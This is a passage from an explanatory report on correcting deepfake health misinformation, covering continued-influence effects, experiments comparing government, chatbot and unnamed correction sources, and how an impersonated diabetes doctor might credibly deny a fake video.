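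One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap. Once people learn that the cupboard was empty, they have nothing else to explain the smoke, so they fall back on the paint. Another is the forgetting behind the sleeper effect, in which people remember a claim after they have forgotten the reason to doubt it. A correction can deal with the first problem by supplying another explanation. Someone who blamed their poor sleep on a hormone imbalance needs to hear what else might cause it, and that the video's maker earned money from the capsules.

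Whether researchers call a correction successful depends on the comparison they make. In Lee and Hameleers' experiment, average belief that cold water is harmful was 2.41 in the control group and 3.10 among people who saw the deepfake. If a correction had then lowered belief to 2.70, it would have been a clear success compared with no correction, removing 0.40 points of false belief. But belief would still have been 0.29 points higher than among people who never saw the video, and this remaining difference is the continued influence.

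Researchers have argued over how to combine these measures. Butler and colleagues reanalysed a meta-analysis of corrections to science misinformation and concluded that corrections work. The original team responded in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) that it had never equated the correction effect with the persistence of misinformation, and that its main analyses concerned what makes corrections work better or worse. Both positions are compatible with corrections reducing the effect of misinformation without eliminating it.

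In an experiment on raw milk, *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that corrections reduced false beliefs, and people's intentions to act on them, for at least a week. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in false claims without making people better at recognising new ones on their own. Viewers who see corrections to an operator's kidney-stone video may therefore still believe the operator's next video, about blood pressure.

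### Who should make the correction

Xu and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a health authority's corrections worked best. They showed 543 Chinese adults the false claim that pregnant women should not get the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. The correction seemed to come from China's National Health Commission, the chatbot DeepSeek or an unnamed online source. It was either one-sided, giving only evidence that the vaccine is safe, or two-sided, acknowledging common worries before answering them. Participants then rated, from 1 (totally wrong) to 7 (totally right), the statement that pregnant women can safely get the vaccine.

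| Apparent source of the correction | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Government health authority | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| Chatbot | 5.09 | 5.56 |
| Unnamed source | 5.26 | 5.59 |

The health authority had an average advantage of 0.41 points over the chatbot, about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.31 points over the unnamed source. The chatbot did no better than the unnamed source. Two-sided corrections had an advantage of about 0.31 points over one-sided ones, and this advantage did not differ significantly between sources.

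These differences are small, and the source accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. No group saw the false claim without a correction, and nobody rated the statement beforehand, so the experiment shows which corrections worked better but not whether any of them reduced false belief. Participants answered immediately, and an audience that distrusts its government might respond differently.

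Other research gives mixed support for using an authoritative source. *Infodemics and health misinformation*, a review of earlier reviews, found that corrections by subject experts have more effect than corrections by others. It also found that misinformation from family or colleagues is harder to correct than misinformation from organisations, which matters when a relative or friend sent the viewer the fake.

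By contrast, the source made little difference in a 2020 experiment with 1,596 Americans, *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*. Participants saw a Facebook feed in which either the World Health Organization or an ordinary user posted a graphic contradicting a false claim. The graphic reduced one of the misperceptions measured, no matter who posted it, and the reduction remained a week later.

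The doctor impersonated in a deepfake seems the obvious person to correct it. Shaw is an expert on diabetes, viewers of the fake already trust his name, and he can say with certainty that he never recommended the supplement. But viewers could believe his denial and still think the supplement works. In a better correction, he would also address the claim and tell people what to do: "I did not make this video. The supplement cannot replace metformin. If you have stopped taking your tablets, call your doctor today."

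But such a video would show the same face and voice as the fake. A viewer who sees Shaw recommend a supplement on Monday and denounce it on Tuesday knows that one video may be false, but not which one. In the detection tests described earlier, people called roughly a quarter to a third of genuine clips fake, so some would probably reject the real denial. A committed follower may want to reject it, especially if the fake Shaw had already claimed that the medical profession was trying to silence him. The seller could also make a second deepfake in which "Shaw" calls the denial a forgery. The uncertainty also helps dishonest doctors, who could dismiss a genuine recording of their own bad advice as a deepfake.

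None of the studies described here tested how viewers respond when an impersonated doctor denies making a video. The evidence on sources suggests having someone else confirm the denial, such as the doctor's hospital, a professional body or a health authority. A signed provenance record would help viewers whose platform displays it. For the doctor's own patients, a letter from the clinic or a notice at the reception desk may work better than another video, because they would not have to judge whether a face on a screen is real.
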